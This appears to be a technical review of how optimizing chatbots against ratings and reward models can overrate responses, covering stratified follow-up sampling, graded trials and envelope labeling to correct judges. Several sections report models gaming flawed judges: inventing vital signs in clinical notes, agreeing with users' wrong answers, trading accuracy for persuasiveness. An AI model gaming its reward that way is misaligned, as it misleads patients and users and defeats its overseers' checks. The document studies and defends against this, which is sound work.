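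Agreement on the better responses rose to 49.2% after GPT-4.1 revised the rubrics by comparing several pairs of strong answers. In medical training runs, the model trained with rubrics refined on strong and varied answers won 34.4% of comparisons against a fixed opponent, up from 21.7% with the original rubrics, and its performance began to decline much later in training. However, GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged these comparisons, so the experiment shows that it helps to agree with GPT-4.1 about the best answers, but it doesn't show whether those answers are better for patients.

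Social media offers a rough parallel. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reported that Facebook asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world." Users were more likely to call a post bad if many people had seen it. Reach isn't the same as a high rating, and the survey recorded opinions rather than consequences. But the pattern would have been hard to find without comparing widely seen posts with others. Facebook then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad and showed them less often. People opened Facebook less, and the company adopted a weaker version.

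### Guessing how much outcomes vary

Neyman allocation requires each stratum's standard deviation, which nobody knows before the follow-ups. A developer could guess it from data that are easier to collect. For exam questions, Liu, Liu and colleagues had a small model answer each question ten times. They expected less variation in whether a larger model would be right when the small model's answers agreed, so they labeled fewer of those questions.

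Liu, Liu and colleagues' main comparison of quotas used one benchmark and one pair of models. Quotas based on estimated standard deviations gave a mean squared error that averaged 84% of the error under uniform sampling. Equal and proportional quotas both came to about 91%, and quotas based on the true standard deviations came to 83%, so the estimates captured nearly all of the available benefit. However, the researchers cautiously added 0.75 to every estimated standard deviation. Because the estimates can't exceed 0.5, no stratum was sampled at more than about 1.7 times the rate of another. The questions also had answers that a computer could check, unlike requests for career advice.

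Kim (2026) found gains of a similar size in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*. Kim calculated how many expert reviews a study could save by sending a larger share of them to strata where an automatic rating predicts the expert's rating poorly. The saving reached 12.9% when the automatic rating predicted well in one stratum and very badly in the other, but barely exceeded 2% when the difference was more moderate.

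These improvements are small compared with the one in the best-of-64 example because the studies estimated plain averages. When estimating a plain average, unequal quotas help only if outcomes vary more in some strata than in others. For best-of-n, most of the gain comes from the weights bⁿ − aⁿ, which the developer can calculate exactly.

Wrong guesses can do harm. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 question-answering systems that cite evidence for their answers. An automatic score estimated the probability that the evidence supported each answer, and human labels recorded whether it did. The study divided each system's 1,000 answers into ten equal strata by score and simulated labeling 250 of them, or 25 per stratum with proportional quotas.

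For one system, the scores in the highest stratum were almost 1, which implied that nearly all the answers there had good support and that there was little variation to measure. The allocation rule therefore cut the stratum's quota from 25 labels to 5. In fact, 23% of those answers lacked support, and the mean squared error for that system was 72% higher than with proportional quotas. For another system, where the five lowest strata really did have no variation, the same rule cut the error in half. The rule reduced the error for 13 of the 19 systems.

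This failure is especially relevant to developers who want to find overrated responses, because it happened in the top stratum and was caused by an overconfident automatic score. A reward model that gives its top-rated responses high scores with too much confidence would likewise make following them up look like a waste of money. When Liu, Zou and colleagues made the automatic scores more confident, the error rose in 26 of the 27 cases they tried. Making the scores less confident lowered it in 20.

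#### Learning from a pilot

Another option is to spend part of the budget on a pilot and use its results to set the remaining quotas. Liu, Zou and colleagues used a fifth of the labels for the pilot. When they pooled all the labels within each stratum, their original rule for learning quotas did worse for all 19 systems than quotas based on the automatic scores. Averaged quotas from the two methods did better than the score-based quotas for 17 systems.

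Pilots can also bias the estimates. If a pilot happens to find similar outcomes in a stratum, the stratum gets few further follow-ups, so the pilot results count heavily in its average. With the original rule, this biased some estimates by up to 1.83 percentage points, and for one system the nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 75% of the time. Rare defects make this worse. A pilot with ten follow-ups in the top 1% of the running example has a 35% chance of finding no overrated responses, which would make the stratum look safer and less variable than it is.

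A developer can avoid both problems by fixing the quotas in advance and setting them proportional to bⁿ − aⁿ, as if outcomes varied equally in every stratum. In the running example, this raises the standard error for best-of-64 by less than 2% compared with perfect Neyman quotas. Liu, Zou and colleagues recommend a similar starting point, with quotas proportional to each stratum's weight in the estimate. They found little reason to use a more elaborate estimator afterwards, because with ten score strata, even the best linear correction based on the scores reduced the mean squared error by only a further 1% to 5%.

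### Tied ratings

Dividing responses into quantiles requires ranking them, but thumbs-up ratings leave all the approved responses tied. If four-fifths of ratings are positive, as on Claude.ai, best-of-n with random tie-breaking would pick an approved response with probability 1 − 0.2ⁿ. This exceeds 99% at n = 3, so raising n further makes almost no difference. Five-star ratings have the same problem if most responses get five stars.

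Splitting a group of tied responses into several strata at random doesn't help. When Liu, Zou and colleagues gave every item the same score and broke the ties at random, the resulting strata were about as useful as no strata. Keeping tied responses together is better. Liu, Liu and colleagues did this with exam questions on which the small model always gave the same answer, and got slightly lower errors on average than when they divided all the questions into equal groups.

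The developer needs a finer measure to distinguish between responses in the tied group. A reward model can provide one by predicting how much people would approve of each response. Facebook did something similar with its news feed. *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories* (Zhang and Chen, 2016) describes how the company asked tens of thousands of people a day to rate how much they wanted to see stories, from one to five stars. It then ranked stories by combining the predicted probability that a person would want to see each one near the top with the predicted probability that they would click, like, comment on or share it. These predictions could differ between two stories that had both received five stars.

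If training will maximize the reward model's score, that score is the natural basis for the strata. Ranking outputs by stars would provide evidence about a different kind of optimization.

A developer can also ask people to choose between two responses that both got top ratings. Facebook's *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories* (2015) describes surveys that showed people two stories and asked which they would rather see. The company compared their choices with the order in which the feed would have shown the stories. Such choices show which of two responses with the same star rating people prefer, but they take more of people's time than ratings and still don't measure later consequences.

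### Easy prompts and generous users

If a developer ranked all responses together, the top stratum would fill up with responses to easy prompts, such as requests for birthday poems, and to users who give everything top marks.

Sampling from the top 1% of ratings across all prompts can waste most of the effort. Suppose differences between prompts and differences between responses to the same prompt each account for half the variation in ratings, and both follow a bell curve. Only a little more than a quarter of the overall top 1% would then be in the top 1% for their own prompt.

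Ranking within each prompt, as in the first step of the procedure, avoids this. If that is too expensive, the developer can at least rank within broad categories such as health or careers. Liu, Zou and colleagues formed score strata separately within existing groups of this kind. However, within a category, an answer to an easy health question can still outrank an answer to a hard one.

If the ratings come directly from people, they need a different correction for generous users. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) notes that a small share of users and items commonly accounts for most of the engagement on a platform, so a few enthusiasts could dominate the top stratum. A developer can rank each rating against the same person's other ratings, but this works only for people who rate often, because the top 5% of 20 ratings is one response and the top 1%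 is less than one.

Correcting ratings for users' generosity also isn't always right. If a developer trains on raw thumbs-up data, generous users' rating habits and the kinds of requests they make both influence the model. A sample that corrects for generosity would miss this effect. The ranking should use the same comparisons that training will make, including unfair ones.

### Lucky ratings

Even a perfectly fair ranking puts some responses in the top stratum by luck, perhaps because the user was in a good mood. These responses look overrated at follow-up, even though they didn't mislead anyone.

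A second rating lets the developer separate luck from systematic overrating. The developer forms the strata using the first rating, then has someone else rate the followed-up responses without seeing the first rating or knowing the outcome. If two ratings of the same response usually have a correlation of 0.6, responses that were two standard deviations above average on the first rating should average 1.2 on the second because of regression to the mean. If their outcomes are worse than expected for responses rated 1.2, luck in the first rating can't explain the shortfall.

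The second rating is a fair check only if it plays no part in choosing the responses. If the developer picked the responses with the highest average of both ratings, some would again be there by luck. The new rater also needs to know enough about the user's situation to judge the answer. A stranger may dislike advice that suited the person who asked for it, and the lower rating would make the first one look lucky.

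None of this is necessary for predicting the mean outcome under best-of-n with the same ratings. Selection by noisy ratings also favors responses that were rated highly by luck, but m(u) already includes their disappointing outcomes. The second rating instead helps identify the kinds of answer that people consistently overrate.

Reward models need separate treatment because they repeat their errors. Scoring the same response twice normally gives the same number, so a second score doesn't reduce the error. A reward model that overvalues confident salary predictions will do so in every training step, whereas one user's good mood affects a single rating. Comparing the model's scores with those of a reward model trained on different people's ratings can show which errors are specific to one model. Errors that both models share probably come from the raters, and training against either model would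 reinforce them.

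## The case for randomized trials of deliberately optimized responses

A developer can test how best-of-64 sampling affects people by trying it on volunteers before release. Supporters of this approach would randomly assign volunteers to receive either optimized or ordinary responses, then compare how the two groups are doing some weeks later.

For single answers chosen by best-of-n, a trial has no real statistical advantage over sampling by rating quantile. With 1,000 follow-ups, either method can estimate the mean outcome under best-of-64 with a standard error of about 0.03 standard deviations. Supporters of trials worry more about what a sample of the base model's answers leaves out. Training can produce answers that the base model almost never gives. Daily users of an optimized chatbot also receive hundreds of optimized answers, and a month of flattery may affect them in ways that a single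 flattering answer doesn't.

### Designing the trial

A graded trial divides people into groups, called *arms*, and applies more optimization pressure in each successive arm. With arms at n = 1, 4, 16 and 64, the system draws 64 responses to every message and scores them with the reward model. The n = 1 arm sees the first response, the n = 4 arm sees the best of the first four, and so on. A developer who has already started training can instead use checkpoints, copies of the model saved at successive points in the run. This removes the need to assume that best-of-n goes wrong in the same way as training.

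Drawing 64 responses in every arm wastes computing, but it keeps waiting times equal across arms. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) found in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* that adding a one-second delay shortened conversations on the Chai companion app by 3%, and a two-second delay by 6%. If the optimized arm were slower, the delay could hide part of the effect of better-rated answers.

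Every arm should get the same prompts. This is easy when the researchers set the task, and sometimes easy when they don't. In *Let AI Entertain You*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2023) could test different subject lines for the same post because the neighborhood network Nextdoor emails each post to about 600 people on average. In a trial of personal advice, no two people will ask exactly the same question about leaving a job, so random assignment can only make the mix of questions similar across arms. The developer also has to randomize people rather than messages, because someone's well-being a month later can't be traced to one message.

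The trial should record the reward model's score, the person's own rating, and the outcome, because the first two can differ. When the Nextdoor team let a reward model choose among five subject lines written by ChatGPT, the predicted appeal was 42% higher than for a single line. But in a live test, choosing among more lines brought no clear gain in engagement over choosing between two, which the team suspected was due to random noise. If people's own ratings don't rise from arm to arm, a trial hasn't tested the effect of higher ratings.

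A no-AI arm is also useful, because without one researchers can't tell a chatbot that polarizes people from one that merely fails to bring them together. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money, and asked which way they were leaning. People then decided without a chatbot, with an ordinary one, or with one prompted to be more sycophantic. Those with opposite leanings ended up further apart with the sycophantic chatbot than with the ordinary one. Compared with deciding alone, the ordinary chatbot brought them 0.22 standard deviations closer together, and the sycophantic one made no detectable difference either way.

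#### Deciding in advance what counts as a warning

Each increase in optimization pressure gives two comparisons, one for ratings and one for outcomes. The clearest warning is a rise in ratings with a fall in outcomes, where the whole 95% confidence interval for the change in outcomes is below zero.

Flattening is harder to establish because a small trial will often find no significant change even when there is one. The developer can set a margin beforehand, say 0.1 standard deviations, and conclude that outcomes have flattened only if the whole confidence interval for the change falls within that margin.

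A trial with four arms has six pairwise comparisons. Even if optimization made no difference, there would be about a 20% chance that at least one comparison looked significant at the usual 5% level. Someone who chose the comparison after seeing the data could fairly easily find a false alarm or a false reassurance. The developer should therefore name the comparisons in advance and correct for their number.

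Dropout can undo the benefit of randomization. If 10% of an arm quits, and the quitters would have fared half a standard deviation worse than those who stayed, the arm will look 0.05 standard deviations better than it was. The error cancels if every arm loses the same kinds of people, but a flattering chatbot may keep people who would quit a blunt one. Ibrahim and colleagues limited dropout fairly well. About 84% of the people with a chatbot completed all 12 sessions, and completion rates did not differ significantly between the chatbots. *Long-term Measurements*, a 2026 review of longitudinal studies, also warns that people may use a chatbot differently when they know researchers are logging their conversations.

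### Choosing at every turn

Best-of-n, as described so far, involves a single choice. In a conversation, a chatbot has to choose a reply at every turn, and each choice affects what the person writes next. It can't draw 64 whole conversations with a person and return the best one, because the person only answers the reply they see.

Optimization pressure adds up over a conversation. Choosing the best of 12 replies has a KL divergence of about 1.6 nats. The probability of a conversation is the product of the probabilities of its turns, so the logarithms add, and the person's messages cancel out because they depend only on what the person has read. Seven turns of best-of-12 therefore come to about 11 nats. Reaching the same divergence with a single choice among complete conversations would take about 160,000 conversations.

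The rule that Chatterjee and Diaconis proved implies that predicting the result from ordinary conversations would take roughly e¹¹, or 60,000, follow-ups, and probably many more. Sampling by rating quantile doesn't solve this, because m(u) describes single responses. We can't tell from a response's quantile how a person will react to it after six earlier replies that a reward model also chose. In a trial, people have the optimized conversations, so researchers can observe the result instead of predicting it.

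Irvine and colleagues ran a graded test of this kind on Chai's users. Their reward model predicted whether the user would keep talking, and the chatbot sent the highest-scoring of 4, 8 or 16 candidate replies at each turn. Compared with 4 candidates, 8 made conversations 6.9% longer on average, and 16 made them 13.6% longer. Engagement was still rising at 16 candidates, the most they tried, but the test didn't measure whether longer conversations benefited users.

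### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports research that followed people long enough to compare early ratings with later consequences. The researchers varied how much a chatbot behaved like someone seeking a relationship, for example by joking, claiming feelings, confiding in the user and showing personal interest in them.

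The trial set the dose with a *steering vector*, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activity as it processes text. Adding the full vector made Meta's Llama 3.1 70B warm and personal, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The trial used five strengths: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Written instructions would have been simpler but less reliable. When simulated users asked for a different style partway through a conversation, models following instructions shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25.

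The trial enrolled 3,534 UK adults. Of these, 2,028 signed up to talk with the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, with about 400 people at each strength. The other 1,506 had one session and answered a survey a month later. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or UK politics. Completion rates were 89% in the four-week study and 87% in the single-session study, and dropout didn't differ between the arms.

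People never found the warm versions (strengths 0.5 and 1) more helpful than the cold ones, but after their first conversation they rated them 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, that gap had shrunk to 4 points, as ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19.

The results for attachment were different. People who used the warm versions reported 6 points more sadness when each week's conversations ended, and the gap grew over the month. They also rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. In the single-session study, warmth had no detectable effect on that likelihood a month later. A follow-up of individual responses could easily have missed an effect that took weeks of conversations to appear.

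At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers were about to shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye to the chatbot, which meant staying longer for no extra pay. In the four-week study, 44% said goodbye. The goodbye rates for the warm and cold versions didn't differ significantly on average, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one.

None of this made people measurably better or worse off. Participants answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being before and after the month. The difference between warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (95% interval −0.02 to 0.10). These intervals make even a modest average effect unlikely, but a month is short, and a few people could be harmed without the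 average changing much. The researchers estimated that for every 23 people given a warm version rather than a cold one, one more came to like the chatbot less while feeling sadder at parting from it. They regard this as an early sign of dependence, though it is based on survey answers and is not a diagnosis.

#### A trait is not a rating

Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences typically used in training overestimate how much people will like relationship-seeking behavior later on. Their data support this for how engaging people find it. But the trial set the strength of the behavior directly, while a developer who trains on ratings strengthens it only as far as ratings reward it. The strongest arm of a trial like this may therefore be a chatbot that optimization would never produce. People liked strength 0.5 best and rated strength 1 lower, so training on their ratings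 would be unlikely to produce the strength 1 version. Similarly, people in Conlon and Schwardmann's study found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

Separate evidence suggests that training on ratings makes a model warmer. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model on ratings that 1,500 people had given two years earlier. They then had 530 of those people talk with the original and fine-tuned models without knowing which was which. People preferred the fine-tuned models, which were also more sycophantic and more relationship-seeking. The experiment included the optimized arm that the four-week trial lacks, but it measured only immediate reactions. Together, the two studies suggest that optimizing for ratings produces warmth that does people no lasting good. This is a reasonable guess rather than a result, because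 the studies used different models and may have involved quite different amounts of warmth.

### Choosing the most persuasive reply

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) optimized replies against a reward model and tested them on people in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. The three studies had 76,977 UK adult participants and tested whether 19 language models could change people's minds on 707 political issues. Participants gave their opinion on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

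The researchers built the reward model by fine-tuning another copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 of their earlier conversations, in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade someone. The reward model predicted, from the conversation so far, how much the person's opinion would move. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies in the second study and 20 in the third, and sent the one with the highest prediction. Conversations averaged seven turns, so choosing among 12 drafts at each turn gives the 11 nats worked out above.

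Training and selection of this kind raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. Choosing replies with the reward model moved opinions a further 2.3 points on average for two Llama models. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, went from moving opinions about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

For the most advanced models, the same method added only about 0.6 points. The researchers suggest that these models' drafts were too similar to give the reward model much to choose from. This is a problem for a graded trial, because n = 20 can raise ratings a lot for one model and only slightly for another. A developer comparing models should report how much ratings rose in each arm as well as n.

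Accuracy fell as persuasiveness increased. A version of GPT-4o with web search checked 466,769 claims from the conversations, and its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. For the Llama models, choosing the most persuasive replies reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The difference between two versions of GPT-4o was much larger. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. But OpenAI had trained both versions for its own purposes, so this comparison can't show that optimizing for persuasion caused the drop.

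The false claims seem to have been a by-product. The reward model gave higher scores to replies with more factual claims, and some of the extra claims were wrong. Telling the largest Llama model to make up information lowered its accuracy but did not make it more persuasive. The reward model was trained to predict only changes of opinion, so a trial that measured only that outcome would have missed the loss of accuracy.

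However, persuasion differs from approval. People may dislike a chatbot that tries hard to change their minds, and the replies they rate highest might contain fewer claims. Accuracy also differs from benefit, since a wrong figure about transport policy may do the listener no harm. The researchers recontacted some participants after a month and found that 36% to 42% of the original change in opinion remained, but those people had talked with GPT-4o before the reward model existed, and nobody followed up the people who got optimized replies. Each study also tested any given model at no more than two levels of pressure, with and without the reward model, which is too few to show whether accuracy would fall faster as pressure increased.

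### What a two-arm trial would miss

A two-arm trial gives the difference between two points on a curve. Which two points the researchers choose can decide the conclusion.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* illustrates the value of testing more than two versions of a chatbot. It had four arms: GPT-5.4-mini with no special instructions, a version told to put accuracy first, and two increasingly sycophantic versions. When a simulated user pressed for a wrong answer, accuracy was 82% for the accuracy-first version, 60% for the ordinary one, and 9% for the most sycophantic. People preferred the ordinary version to the accuracy-first one, so a trial with only those two arms would suggest that people reward a chatbot for giving in. A trial with only the ordinary and most sycophantic versions would suggest the opposite, because accuracy fell sharply and approval didn't detectably improve. Across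 all four arms, as sycophancy increases, approval appears to rise and then level off while accuracy keeps falling. However, the accuracy figures came from a separate benchmark, and the emails that participants wrote with the chatbot's help were about equally good in every arm.

Kirk and colleagues also found that engagement and attachment both peaked at strength 0.5, which a comparison of only the coldest and warmest versions would not have shown. They estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.28, so making such a model slightly warmer would probably raise its ratings, but making it much warmer probably would not.

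With enough arms, researchers can also check whether the arms that do best on a quick measure do best on a slow one. In a 30-day test, Irvine and colleagues compared three reward models with no reward model. The one that predicted whether users would keep talking lengthened conversations the most, by 24%, but raised the share of users still returning on day 30 the least, by 12%. Another, which predicted whether users would accept a reply without asking for a new one, lengthened conversations by only 4% but raised the share still returning by 25%. Returning to an app isn't a benefit in itself, but a developer who chose between these two models by conversation length would have picked the one that kept fewer users.

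Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested 15 combinations of model and conversation type. They measured how much each combination increased people's support for a petition and how many more people signed it. The correlation between the two effects was only 0.05, though with only 15 data points the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. A second study with eight persuasion strategies also found no significant correlation, and one of the best strategies for changing opinions was the worst at getting signatures. It is therefore risky to ask people what they think or intend straight after a conversation instead of finding out what they do.

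The running example shows why a trial needs arms at several levels of optimization. Its mean outcomes, in standard deviations, are 0.00 at n = 1, 0.51 at n = 4, 0.85 at n = 16, 1.04 at n = 64, 0.87 at n = 256 and −0.04 at n = 1,000. If a trial compared only n = 1 and n = 256, it would find a large benefit, and the developer might adopt n = 256 without learning that n = 64 is better. Comparing only n = 1 and n = 1,000 would show almost no difference, so the developer might abandon a method that helps people a great deal at moderate n.

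Even four arms at n = 1, 4, 16 and 64 would show outcomes improving at every step. The gains would shrink, but this would happen even if no responses were overrated, because each fourfold increase in n raises the selected response's rating by less than the one before. To find where outcomes start to worsen before users are exposed to it, the developer needs at least one arm with much stronger optimization than it plans to use, and volunteers willing to receive answers that may be worse for them.

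## The case for labelling what training against the rating could produce

A trial can show how optimized answers affect people, but only after volunteers have received them. A developer who mainly wants to keep training from going wrong could instead have experts check some responses before any user sees them, correct the rating, and only then train against it. Dandapanthula and colleagues conclude that the experts should check the responses that training might make common, however rarely the base model produces them now.

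### Correcting the rating before training

The method has three steps.

1. Label. The developer chooses a *query distribution*, written ρ, which sets how likely each response is to go to the experts. The developer draws n responses from it and gets a *label* for each one, meaning an expert's careful judgment of its true value.
2. Correct. The developer uses the labels to repair the rating, for example by retraining a reward model or rewriting an AI judge's instructions.
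3. Train. The developer optimizes the base model against the corrected rating.

The developer needs these labels only to expose mistakes in the rating, not to estimate an average, so it can look wherever mistakes would do the most damage.

Let h(x) be the true value of response x, j(x) its original rating and r(x) its corrected rating. Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that training follows the exponential reweighting formula exactly. They score a trained model by the mean true value of its responses, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the base model. The best possible score belongs to a model trained directly on h, and the *regret* is how far the model trained on r falls short of it. They prove that

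regret ≤ (β/2) × C × Var_ρ(h − r).

The variance, called the *correction error*, measures how much the corrected rating's difference from the true value varies among responses like the labeled ones. A constant error has no variance and does no harm, because adding the same amount to every rating doesn't change which responses training favors.

Suppose we trained a separate model against each rating (1 − t)r + th, for t from 0 to 1. The *coverage factor* C is the largest ratio between any response's probability under one of these models and its probability under ρ.

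C enters the bound because the regret is exactly β times the integral over t of the variance of h − r under the trained models, weighted by 1 − t. The developer can estimate that variance only where there are labels. If a response is at most C times as common in a trained model as in the query distribution, its error counts at most C times as much under the trained model. The weights 1 − t integrate to one half, which gives the 2 in the formula.

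In the earlier model, one response in a thousand is bad and an AI judge overrates it, so training raises the share of bad responses to 96%. C is about 960 if the labelled responses come from the base model, but it would be only 2 if half the labelled responses were bad.

### The envelope

The developer can't calculate C because it depends on the unknown h. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore consider a class of ratings that might include h and r, and look for the query distribution that minimizes the worst-case C.

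The *envelope* assigns each response the highest probability that any model trained against a rating in the class would give it. Dividing these maximum probabilities by their sum, Z, turns them into a distribution. Suppose three responses are possible, with maximum probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. Z is 2, so the envelope distribution gives them 45%, 30% and 25% of the labels, and the worst-case ratio is 2 for all three. Any other split would give at least one response a smaller share, raising its ratio above 2. Yuri Shtarkov proved this result in 1987 for a problem in data compression.

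To get a usable formula, Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that neither the truth nor the corrected rating is too far from the original rating. Among the optimized model's responses, the difference may have a standard deviation of at most M and a total range of at most S. The envelope then depends only on s, the probability that the optimized model gives a response. If S is no more than 2M, the maximum probability of a response is s × w(s), where

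w(s) = 1 / (s + (1 − s)·e^(−βS)).

The weight w(s) is larger for rarer responses, so the envelope is the optimized model's distribution with some probability moved to responses the model seldom gives. With βS = ln 100, for example, the weight is about 2 for a response that makes up half of the optimized model's output, about 50 for one that makes up 1%, and about 99 for one that makes up 0.01%.

The developer can sample from the envelope by training a model against the uncorrected rating, drawing responses from it, and accepting each one with probability w(s)/e^(βS). In the example, the developer accepts 2% of draws of the first response, 50% of the second and 99% of the third. The language model supplies s, so the developer needs no labels at this stage.

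Rejection sampling becomes impractical when βS is large. It would have needed an average of 240,000 draws per accepted output in one simulated problem and 13 million in another. The alternative is to train a model to maximize the rating plus a bonus of ln(w)/β. The exact solution to that training problem is the envelope. Dandapanthula and colleagues recovered the envelope this way in small problems where they could list every output, but they haven't shown that the method works for a language model.

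#### How close is the rating to the truth?

Assuming that the truth is close to the rating is awkward, because developers buy labels when they worry that it isn't. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that developers typically can't verify this assumption. Larger values of M and S make the assumption safer but weaken the guarantee.

Their experiment with clinical notes illustrates the trade-off. The rating and the reference score both ran from 0 to 1. The researchers used M = 1 and an S of at least 2, which allows for every possible disagreement between two such scores, so the assumption held automatically. But the smallest achievable coverage factor is Z, which equals the sampler's acceptance rate multiplied by e^(βS). With β = 10 and an acceptance rate of about 80%, Z is nearly 400 million or more. With a factor that large, the bound guarantees nothing useful after eight labels. The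 theory is a reason to try the envelope, but the evidence that it works in practice comes from the experiments.

### Finding K rare errors

Dandapanthula and colleagues also count the labels a developer would need in their simple model of an overrating judge. This version of the model has one good output and K equally likely bad ones with total probability ε. A label corrects only the labeled output's rating, so the developer has to label every bad output at least once.

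This is the *coupon collector's problem*. Someone who draws at random from K equally common coupons needs about K ln K draws to collect them all, because the last few take a long time to appear. When labels come from the base model, only a fraction ε of them are for bad outputs, so the developer needs about (K ln K)/ε labels. The envelope gives every bad output a probability of at least 1/(2(K+1)) under strong optimization pressure, so a small multiple of K ln K labels is enough. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that no query distribution can do substantially better. With 100 bad outputs and ε = 0.001, finding them all takes roughly 500 labels at best, compared with 500,000 from the base model.

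Having only one good output makes the problem easier than it would be in practice, where a chatbot has an astronomical number of rare, harmless answers. Before labelling, the envelope can't distinguish these from rare harmful ones, so both use up labels. In simulations with four bad outputs that the judge overrated to different degrees, envelope labels removed over 90% of the regret within 16 labels when there was one good output, but it took up to 64 labels when there were 13.

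This approach is therefore practical for a developer only if each label provides information about other responses. An expert who spots an invented salary figure can add a rule against all invented figures, and K is then the number of kinds of error instead of the number of individual texts. In the running example, the expert would see the error in almost any response from a heavily optimized model, but rarely in responses from the base model.

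The reweighting formula may also exaggerate the danger from the rarest errors. It multiplies the odds of an overrated response no matter how rarely the base model gives it, but training can reinforce only responses that come up during the run. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on math problems with AI judges that had known flaws. The model first exploited the flaw with the highest product of two rates, how often the starting model gave answers that exploited it and how often the judge accepted those answers. Labelling errors that a short training run would never encounter is wasted effort.

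### Clinical notes with invented vital signs

In the main experiment, a small language model, Qwen3-4B, wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctors talking with patients. The judge, Qwen3-8B, rated each note for completeness, giving up to two points for each of nine sections, such as medical history, vital signs and treatment plan.

This rating can reward made-up details. In one transcript, the doctor said only that the patient's vital signs looked completely normal. The note listed a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and several other exact readings, and the judge gave the note 18 points out of 18.

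OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra stood in for a reviewing physician. It scored the quality of each note from 0 to 1 and counted invented readings. It gave the note just described 0.5 and found six invented readings.

The researchers compared eight labeled notes from the base model with eight from the envelope. For each set, another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, studied where the judge and the reference disagreed and rewrote the judge's scoring rules. The researchers then trained the base model against each corrected judge and tested it on 16 new transcripts. They repeated the process three times. In the table, severe fabrication means at least three invented readings in one note.

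| Training updates | Severe fabrication, base-model labels | Severe fabrication, envelope labels | Quality, base-model labels | Quality, envelope labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.651 | 0.651 |
| 32 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.663 | 0.659 |
| 64 | 15.1% | 2.1% | 0.589 | 0.666 |
| 128 | 19.8% | 1.0% | 0.563 | 0.658 |

After 32 updates, the source of the labels made no difference, and a developer who stopped there would have seen nothing wrong with either judge. After 128 updates, the difference in quality was 0.095, with a 95% interval from 0.049 to 0.150.

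Envelope labels stopped training from making the notes worse but didn't clearly make training worthwhile. Quality ended at 0.658, hardly above the untrained model's 0.651, although the original judge's completeness score rose from 0.830 to 0.852.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. One of the three repetitions accounted for 26 of the 38 severe fabrications that followed base-model labels at 128 updates. In another repetition, at 64 updates, 13 of 64 notes had severe fabrications with base-model labels and none did with envelope labels. The gap was much smaller when the researchers kept that repetition's labels and scoring rules and reran only the training with two new random seeds, with 15 of 128 notes for base-model labels and 10 of 128 for envelope labels.

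In that same repetition, the rules written from base-model labels also warned against turning "vitals normal" into specific readings. But under those rules a false claim usually only capped a section at one point, while a note with no vital signs got zero, so inventing readings could still raise the score. The rules written from envelope labels gave zero for any invented set of readings. Some of the difference may therefore come from how harsh a penalty the editing model happened to write, which eight labels can influence but not determine.

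A single run with older models gave a similar result. Qwen2.5 models wrote and judged the notes, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was both the reference and the editor. Severe fabrication rose from 0.8% before training to 22% after training with the uncorrected judge. It was 17% with a judge corrected using base-model labels and 0.2% with one corrected using envelope labels. Each figure is based on 1,600 notes.

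No physician reviewed any of these notes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that published audits of AI-written clinical notes find omissions to be the main error, and that AI judges detect them more reliably when working from a structured list of facts than when comparing the note with the transcript. GPT-5.6 Terra compared these notes with the transcripts directly. Envelope labels led to shorter notes as well as fewer unsupported claims, so their quality score may be too high if some of the missing text was useful.

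### Agreeing with a user's wrong answer

The second experiment left out rewriting and training to isolate the effect of which responses get labels. Qwen3.8-27B answered 58 trivia questions after a user had tentatively suggested a wrong answer. Given a factual hint and a choice between the correct answer and the user's, it chose the user's 3.1% of the time. The judge had instructions to reward agreement with the user. Applying the reweighting formula with β = 4 raised the error rate to 37.7%.

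Each label replaced the judge's score for one answer with the truth. After 256 labels from the base model, the error rate was still 33.5%. After 256 from the envelope, it was 2.1%, lower than the model's rate before any optimization. Base-model labels were nearly useless because 97% of them went to correct answers, which the judge wasn't overrating, while half of the envelope labels went to wrong answers.

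Labeling all 116 answers took an average of 450 draws from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 from the base model. The ratio of about 31 is close to 1/ε, since the model gave wrong answers 3.1% of the time.

The close match with the theory is expected, because the experiment shares the theory's main assumptions. It uses the exact formula, and a label on one question doesn't help with any other. The envelope needed between four and five labels per question to reduce the error to about 2%, which would be infeasible for a chatbot that receives millions of different prompts.

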